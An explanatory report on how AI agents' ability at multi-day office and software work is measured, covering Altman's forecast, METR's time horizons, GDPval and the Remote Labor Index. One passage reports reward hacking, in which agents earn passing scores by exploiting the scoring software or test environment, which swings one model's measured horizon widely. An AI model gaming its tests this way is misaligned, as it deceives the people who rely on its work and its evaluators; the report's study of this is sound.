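# AI agents on multi-day knowledge work, and how to check forecasts that they will match junior professionals

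## What counts as multi-day work and as junior-level competence

In a February 2025 blog post called *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman (2025) describes a software engineering agent, an AI system that carries out assignments by taking actions on a computer. He supposes that it can do most of what an engineer with a few years at a top company can do, "for tasks up to a couple of days long", but that it needs a lot of supervision and is surprisingly bad at some things. He still asks readers to "imagine it as a real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker", then to imagine a million of them, and then agents like it in every field of knowledge work.

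Altman gives no date, saying only that OpenAI's agents will "eventually" feel like coworkers and that the engineering agent will "eventually" have these abilities. He also mentions a decade from now and the year 2035, but for what people in general will be able to do with AI. No test result could therefore count against the forecast as written.

Companies now give agents assignments of roughly two days' work, such as financial models, legal reviews, software rewrites and research experiments. Whether agents match junior professionals on this work depends a good deal on how one defines a two-day task, success and "junior".

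### Agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act in a loop. The model generates a request to, for example, open a file, search the web or run some code. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. This software, which also supplies the model's instructions and any memory it has, is called the scaffold or harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the prompt and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop.

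A score on this kind of work therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model look incapable. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the real test and adjusts them to remove spurious failures.

### Three meanings of "long"

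Suppose an investment bank asks a first-year analyst on Monday morning to value a packaging manufacturer that a client may buy. The analyst builds a spreadsheet model from the manufacturer's accounts, compares the result with the prices of similar firms, writes a short memo and hands everything over on Tuesday evening.

The valuation's task length is two working days, the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR proposed measuring agents by task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), because agents often seemed to have the skills for each single step but to fail at stringing many steps together. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The hours have to belong to one piece of work. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times,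 since a thousand people could share them out. The valuation can't be divided that way, because a wrong debt figure on Monday would make Tuesday's price wrong.

Task length also depends on which skilled person does the task. METR mostly times contractors who know the field but not the project, so its two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An analyst who valued another packaging firm last month might need only one day to value this one.

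How long an agent runs is different from how long its task would take a person. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one stretch in a thousand went past 45 minutes or so. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This does not conflict with Anthropic's figures, which measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted by a user. Similarly, if a company announces that its agent ran for thirty hours, readers still cannot tell how hard the task was.

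Another measure is calendar time, the span over which a task stays open while circumstances change. *ClawMark* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 simulated office tasks, each covering two to six working days. Between the days, emails arrive and records change, sometimes without notice. In one six-day task, the agent handles a fire-damage insurance claim. A rate table changes partway through, and the agent must not approve or reject the claim until the fire department's final report arrives. On the tasks with exactly three days, six of the seven agents scored lower on the second day than on the first. A task that spans six calendar days may involve only a few hours of labour, so it can be long in calendar time but short by METR's measure.

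### Attempts, rubrics and human baselines

Now let an agent try the valuation. The plainest measure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Anthropic sets two other measures beside it: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

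If p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 75%, then over three independent attempts pass@3 (at least one success) is about 98% and pass^3 (three successes) is about 42%. The higher figure helps the bank only if someone there can pick the sound valuation out of three, which takes an experienced person's time. Since a manager normally gives a junior an assignment once, pass@1 is the natural measure for claims about AI coworkers.

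Real attempts at the same task are not independent, though. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% may therefore be reliable on a good share of its assignments and consistently fail on others, and a manager who knows which are which can get much more out of it than one would expect from the average.

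Success is harder to judge for a valuation than for a computer program, where tests either pass or fail. Professionals usually write a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. The criteria for a valuation might be that the revenue matches the latest audited accounts, the model subtracts net debt, and the memo gives reasons for the discount rate. If an agent meets 19 of 20 criteria but doesn't subtract net debt, its average score is 95%. The attempt still fails under the all-criteria pass rate, which is the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and a client who relied on the valuation might well overpay.

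The two ways of counting can give very different results. In *ClawMark*, the best agent of spring 2026 earned 75.8% of the weighted points, but no agent passed every check on more than 20% of the tasks. An employer's standard probably falls somewhere between these. A reviewer at the bank will fix a missing axis label but send the work back if a debt figure is missing. A rubric reflects that difference only if its writers weight the criteria or make some of them disqualifying. Somebody also has to apply the rubric, whether with code, with another language model or by reading the work. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it.

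Interpreting an agent's score also requires a human baseline, which is the measured result of people on the same tasks under comparable conditions. An agent that meets every criterion 25% of the time is nearly equal to first-year analysts if they do so 30% of the time with the same files and the same two days, but far behind if they do so 90% of the time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls on developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. These details matter for office work too, because five volunteers from an online marketplace don't represent a bank's analysts, and a person who may phone a colleague is taking a different test from the agent.

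### What juniors do besides the task itself

Junior-level competence means doing the assignments that employers give to people in the first years of a profession, under ordinary supervision and at a quality the employer accepts. Ordinary supervision is limited to a senior person explaining the assignment, answering questions and reviewing the draft before it goes to a client. Many tests instead measure whether an AI agent can complete a task with no human intervention along the way. This is stricter than ordinary work because the agent gets no help, but easier in that whoever wrote the test may already have done part of the junior's job.

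Finding the right files is the clearest example of work that a job requires and the usual test leaves out. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) compares the usual test to an interview case, where the interviewer supplies the relevant papers, and notes that in a job the papers lie somewhere in the company's systems. Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records that a real company had donated, and two industry experts turned events from its history into eight assignments. The agents got either a folder picked by one expert, typically of nine items, or all the files that an employee in that post could open, which numbered in the hundreds. Agents built on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol met 76.7% of the criteria with the folder and 68.0% with the full set. Once they had found the evidence for a criterion, they passed about equally often either way (83% and 84%), so the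 drop came from evidence they never reached. With only eight assignments from one company, the size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points), and on one assignment the agents did better with the full set. Having to search does seem to lower current agents' scores, but they keep most of what they score with the folder.

A junior also asks when something is missing. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) cast the agent as a corporate intern and withheld things it needed, such as a password or a manual, so that it had to search for them or get them from simulated colleagues. GLM-5, the best of ten models, completed 45% of the tasks. Fu and colleagues broke down six models' scores by type of task, and each model's lowest or second-lowest score was on tasks that depended on this sort of exploration. Agents in everyday use do ask for clarification.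 Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to do so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments. When people interrupted the agent, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Taking correction and learning from it are harder to test. Fu and colleagues let agents built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 work for a day, told them which checkpoints they had missed, had them write down lessons, and then gave them the same types of task with new details. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.36 to 0.33. But when a person gave hints during the work about how to proceed, GPT-4o's average on a subset of hard tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.83.

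Those models were already old when the tests appeared. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on series of 16 to 32 tasks in simulated applications. Agents did much better when they could keep notes between tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 25 points out of 100 without notes and 74 with them. Some of that gain comes from the tests' design, since the tasks in a series rely on the same facts and a limited budget keeps the agent from looking everything up again.

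The models were weakest at revising their notes. Huang and colleagues changed some of the facts during each series without announcing it. After the first task that a change affected, no model had recorded more than 37.63% of the updates it needed, though several caught up over later tasks. An analyst at the bank with the same weakness would find and use the new template on Tuesday, then open the old one again on Thursday.

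### Six things a gradable forecast must state

Altman's passage fully or partly settles some of these matters and leaves others open. Altman would have to state six things to turn it into a forecast that someone could mark right or wrong. The right-hand column of the table states them for the bank's valuation, using invented terms.

| What to state | In Altman's passage | A version someone could grade |
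|---|---|---|
| Domain | Software engineering, then every field of knowledge work | Valuations of manufacturing firms for a possible buyer |
| Task length | Up to a couple of days | 12 to 20 hours for an analyst new to the firm in question |
| Quality bar | Not stated | A senior reviewer accepts the draft after at most one hour of corrections |
| Supervision allowed | "lots of human supervision and direction" | Written answers to the agent's questions, no hints about method |
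| Comparison group | Engineers at a top company with a few years' experience | First-year analysts at large banks, with the same files |
| Date | "eventually" | 31 December 2027 |

These entries are the core of the forecast's resolution criteria, the rules a forecaster sets in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The criteria still need to specify how many valuations to grade and how large a difference counts to be complete.

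The domain matters because results in one field carry over poorly to others. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast about "every field" combines forecasts that will come true years apart, if they all do. The quality bar is easy to confuse with the comparison group. The bar is the standard a valuation has to meet, and the comparison group determines how often an agent has to meet it. If reviewers accept 60% of first-year analysts' drafts, an agent whose drafts they accept at the same rate has reached junior level.

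Generous and strict readers of the same forecast will differ most over supervision. On the same kind of work, GPT-4o scored 0.24 on its own and 0.83 with hints from a person who knew how to do it. Altman's forecast allows for "lots" of supervision, which would cover those hints. An employer who has to supply them for every assignment might reasonably say that the agent doesn't count as a junior hire.

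A date alone does not make a forecast much easier to check either. In January 2025, a month before *Three Observations*, Altman wrote in another essay, *Reflections*, that 2025 may be the year when agents first "join the workforce" and make a real difference to what companies produce. He gave no domain, task length or comparison group, and because he wrote "may", no outcome could have proved him wrong.

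## METR's time horizons, from minutes to days

Altman's imagined engineer handled tasks of up to a couple of days, and METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to place real agents on that scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's March 2025 announcement, describes the method. By May 2026, METR's chart showed an agent with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR's figure has a narrower meaning than Altman's description, though the task lengths are similar, and that meaning depends on how METR converts results on about two hundred test tasks into a number of hours.

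### How METR computes a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, 170 in the original paper, all scored by software. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's day that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and range from one minute to 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the agent has to infer from examples how to reformat a set of data files, then write a program to do it. The last seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

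Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If two people finish in four and nine hours, the task counts as six hours long.

Failed attempts don't enter the calculation, and there were a lot of them. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. It is natural to set an agent that completes half its tasks against a professional who completes nearly all of them, but METR's contractors were not that professional. (Their 51% mixes short tasks with long ones, so it isn't a human baseline for any particular length either.)

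Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six under METR's current procedure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the threshold for success at human level. On RE-Bench, for instance, an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

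p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task length, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates from the agent's runs. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. With natural logarithms, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h / t)^β.

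For example, METR gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, (16 / 3.1)^β = 4 and β ≈ 0.845. For a 40-hour task, a full working week, the odds of success are (16 / 40)^0.845 ≈ 0.46, and the chance of success is 0.46 / 1.46, or roughly 32%. The same curve gives about 64% for a task of one working day and 91% for a task of one hour.

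The 32% chance on the 40-hour task is an extrapolation. METR labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite, and the 50% horizon, given as "16 hours or more", could be longer than 16 hours. If it were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, the chance on the 40-hour task would be 41%.

The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is the more useful figure for someone who wants to hand over work and rely on getting it back done, and it is less than half a working day. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and METR (2026) points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit its top and its bottom separately. An agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a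 lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure horizons at still higher standards such as 99%, and that a few broken tasks could then spoil the result.

A horizon describes a group of tasks better than it describes any one of them. As with GPT-5, repeated runs at the same task mostly have the same outcome. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone set the odds and each run were independent. So the 32% for a week-long task would mean that the agent can do roughly a third of such tasks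 and can't do most of the others. The curve can't show why success falls with length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, uses repeated runs to study whether agents fail at a constant rate as they work.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

On the original suite, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. People often quote this as "seven months". The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

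To see what lay behind the rise, they read a sample of failed runs. A version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. (Its failures came on harder tasks, since it had solved more of the easy ones.)

The table continues the series with figures from METR's chart, as given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). It also includes GPT-2 and Mythos Preview.

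| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added to the chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Growth since 2024 has been faster than one doubling every seven months. The original paper showed signs of this: o3 was clearly above the long-run line, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and most stayed within their earlier intervals. It put the doubling time since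 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. Moss, who fitted the same suite, describes the trend as a doubling about every four months.

Forecasts that extrapolate the chart, such as *AI 2027*, depend heavily on whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven. Kwa and colleagues projected that it would reach one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growing from 16 hours in spring 2026 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, which would be complete around the middle of 2027 at four months each and in spring 2028 at seven. Even at the slower pace, the horizon would reach a working month before the paper's range begins in mid-2028, because it has already grown faster than the paper's trend.

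The chart also leaves out some models. METR measures only those it has the capacity to measure, and after the May 2026 update it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. A forecast about "the best METR horizon" on some date could therefore fail simply because METR hadn't tested the best model.

### The suite of November 2026

METR's original task suite had become too easy. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of the tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, slightly shorter than before.

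The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. It also adds more open-ended tasks, where success is partly a matter of judgment. In one of these, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful when they scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

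These results are more relevant to an employer than another doubling in programming would be. A bank has no automatic test for whether the discount in a memo is well argued. Developers have used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, very effectively in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to use where nobody can define success exactly or where success takes months to show, as with the choice of a research direction. If much of the recent growth in horizons comes from this kind of training, it will probably carry over only partly to work that needs judgment.

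Two tasks are limited evidence, though. The evaluation designs were not compared with a human baseline, and METR's staff might also find a new researcher's first design useless. The task of grading philosophical arguments does have a human comparison, but few junior professionals do that kind of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark results, welcomed the more creative evaluations, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and called for much more work of this kind.

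### How firm the numbers are

The best agents' horizons depend almost entirely on the longest tasks in the suite, which are the ones METR knows least about. *Efficiency vs Capability* notes that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite have lengths measured from human attempts. The other lengths are mostly estimates. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated lengths across the whole suite at 29%. An expert's estimate of twenty hours may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and nobody has done the task to check. At least some of the lengths of the tasks added in November 2026 are also estimates, so the longer suite doesn't remove this problem.

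The suite also has too few tasks that the best agents fail. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its 12-hour estimate came with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that readers should take the noise in this figure seriously. Lee concludes that the jump to 12 hours, double the figure for the best model two months earlier, may have been real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

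Longer tasks alone would not solve the problem of cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring software or the test environment instead of doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for reward hacking in agents' runs, and several reviewers then decide how to rescore the suspicious ones. In June 2026, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR did not regard the figures as robust.

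The measured time horizon is higher if cheated runs count as successes than if they count as failures. The highest of the three figures is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. An employer has good reason to count cheated runs as failures, because software that games its own tests is no use to whoever ordered it. But this strict count may understate an agent's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. A forecast of a time horizon therefore needs to specify in advance how cheated runs will be counted. Otherwise, whether it came true could depend on which rule is applied to the same runs.

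The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the trend line hardly changes. A robustness check from November 2026 also found that the doubling time was stable and the horizons were not. The slope is still sensitive to errors that affect some models more than others. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so it had also made the trend look slightly steeper. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) expects this sensitivity to increase as agents succeed at more of the suite's tasks.

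Even a well-measured past trend may not settle how time horizons will grow. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to the January 2026 data, and they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR argues for an exponential trend because it fitted AI models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. METR also sees no evidence of the slowdown that an S-shaped trend would need. The straight line's poor fit is a good argument against horizons growing by a constant number of hours each year, but choosing between Moss's four trajectories would require data that did not yet exist.

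### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, examined a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Their October 2026 re-analysis used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the relation between length and difficulty from the data. They replaced log t with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required that difficulty never fall as length rises. All 26 systems share the same spline.

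In a fuller version, they also estimate how difficult each task is from which systems solved it. This method, item-response theory, is also used in standardized school tests to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The time a task takes people then helps predict its difficulty but doesn't fully determine it, so two tasks that each take people an hour can differ in how hard they are for AI.

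The spline is close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For the systems in the data, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder than one that takes 3 minutes. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

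To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results for the families they had set aside. Both versions did better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from noise, and it becomes clear only when the results are pooled across systems.

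The correction mostly affects systems from GPT-4's generation. Six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes get substantially different values, some outside METR's own 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the re-analysis adds no reason to distrust a figure like 12 hours. It does not dispute the exponential growth either. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling got almost exactly METR's published series (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may track ability on these tasks very well, but horizons in human minutes somewhat less well.

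The finding matters more for tasks longer than those in the old suite. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a month, horizons could jump from days to weeks with only a small gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons could stall even while agents keep improving at the same rate. Results on shorter tasks can't show which will happen, so a forecaster who extends the line from 16 hours to a working month is assuming that difficulty increases from day-long to week-long tasks much as it does from tasks of a few hours to day-long ones.

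### Why an eight-hour horizon does not automate an eight-hour job

METR says on its website that a horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its reasons concern the people who set the times, the fields the tasks come from, and how tidy the tasks are.

The people whose times set METR's scale start each task with no prior context. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of real changes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 16-hour task on METR's scale would take somebody who knows the project one to three hours.

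A newcomer's time is a reasonable comparison for junior staff, since a first-year analyst in her first month is new to nearly everything at the bank. The comparison gets worse as she learns the firm's files and habits. METR's contractors also have years more experience in their field than she does, and their pay is unusual. *Efficiency vs Capability* describes an hourly rate of $50 to $100, plus one bonus for success that grows with the time spent and another for finishing faster than everyone else. These incentives encourage opposite behavior, and their net effect on the measured task lengths is hard to guess.

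The field matters even more for office work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with horizons of very different lengths. In some fields the idea of a horizon may not work at all, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this relation was weak for video-understanding tasks, and an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If the relation is also weak for valuations, knowing that an analyst takes two days to value the packaging manufacturer would give the bank little idea of whether an agent can do it, so the bank would need to test agents on valuations.

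METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a scoring program, and the requirements don't change partway through. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a limited resource can run out. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In later work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, since code can pass every test and still not be something a colleague would accept.

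In the original paper, agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, but their success rate rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. That evidence only covers models up to early 2025, and even the messier half consisted of tasks that software could score. Company records now provide a harder test. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. Naam argues from such records, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their measured time horizons.

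## Agent work compared with a professional's: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR's scale depends mostly on tasks that software can score. For a memo or a floor plan, testers can instead ask a person to compare the agent's finished work with a professional's, made from the same instructions, and judge which is better. Two such tests came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and their results look hard to reconcile. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, reports that GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of freelance projects, reports that an agent built on the same model did as well as the professional on 1.7% of them.

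### Office tasks with everything in the prompt

Patwardhan and colleagues drew GDPval's tasks from 44 occupations, in fields from law and finance to health care and property, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. They took the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. People from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request and the expert's own deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Two thirds of the tasks also include reference files. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

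Half of these 220 tasks take a professional five hours or less, and three quarters take ten hours or less, according to times that the experts reported and other experts checked. The longest takes 100 hours. Most GDPval tasks therefore take a day or less, and fewer than a quarter are multi-day assignments.

Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and the files, then rank two or more deliverables without being told who or what produced them. Grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because Claude's often used the first person and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

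Graders also disagreed a good deal. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders, defined as 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, averaged 71%, compared with 50% for two people picking winners by coin toss. Preferring one memo to another is evidently in part a matter of taste, and a single verdict doesn't mean much, though an average over 2,000 of them is steadier.

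The best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI's models improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. All of these models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the agents of late 2026 would do.

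GDPval's prompts supply the context each task needs, which may include where in the reference files to find a figure, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified by the standards of their job. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed such guidance, cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed and where to find it. In the earlier bank example, a manager who writes "take net debt from note 14 and give me a two-page memo" has already done part of the analyst's thinking. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, on unwritten knowledge of a firm or on talking to people.

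### What it means to lose to an expert

A model that loses a comparison in GDPval may still have produced something useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review a sample of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. These reviewers rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including around 3% as catastrophic (for example, a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer). In 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. They considered the remaining 48% or so acceptable but weaker than the expert's work.

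If these shares hold for everything GPT-5 did not win, at most 18% of all its deliverables were unusable (29% of 61%). Its success rate is therefore 39% if the work has to beat that of someone with 14 years' experience, but at least 82% if the work only has to be usable.

The choice of bar matters just as much for how much time an employer saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

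M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time for the review, H the time the expert needs for the task, and w the model's win rate. For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes, R is 109 minutes and M is between four and five minutes. With w at 39%, the total comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model, even though the model on its own is 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the expert would lose time.

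But if the expert redoes only the 18% of deliverables that are unusable, the expected time drops to about 186 minutes, and the expert is 2.2 times as fast. Which figure is more realistic depends on the client. The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes that get past the review. For a valuation that sets the price of a company, one such mistake could cost more than a year of saved hours is worth. However, the formula counts all the review time against the model. A manager has to review a junior's draft too, so the model would compare better with a junior than the formula implies.

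### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had completed an average of 89 jobs there, and paid them for samples of past projects. Most of the 240 projects in the final set came from these freelancers, and the rest were found elsewhere online or made to order. Each project includes a client brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours. The whole set is worth about $144,000.

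Video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture make up much of the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires teamwork or conversation with the client. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and most legal work, because the files contain personal data. The index's projects are therefore harder for AI than those on Upwork as a whole, and they have very little in common with what an analyst or a trainee lawyer produces.

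Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and score it 1, 2 or 3. A 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a 3 means that it is better than the freelancer's work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design can meet every item on a rubric and still look amateurish.

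In October 2025, the best of six agents, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in 18% of deliverables and missing parts in 36%, and they marked 46% as poor work. Failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

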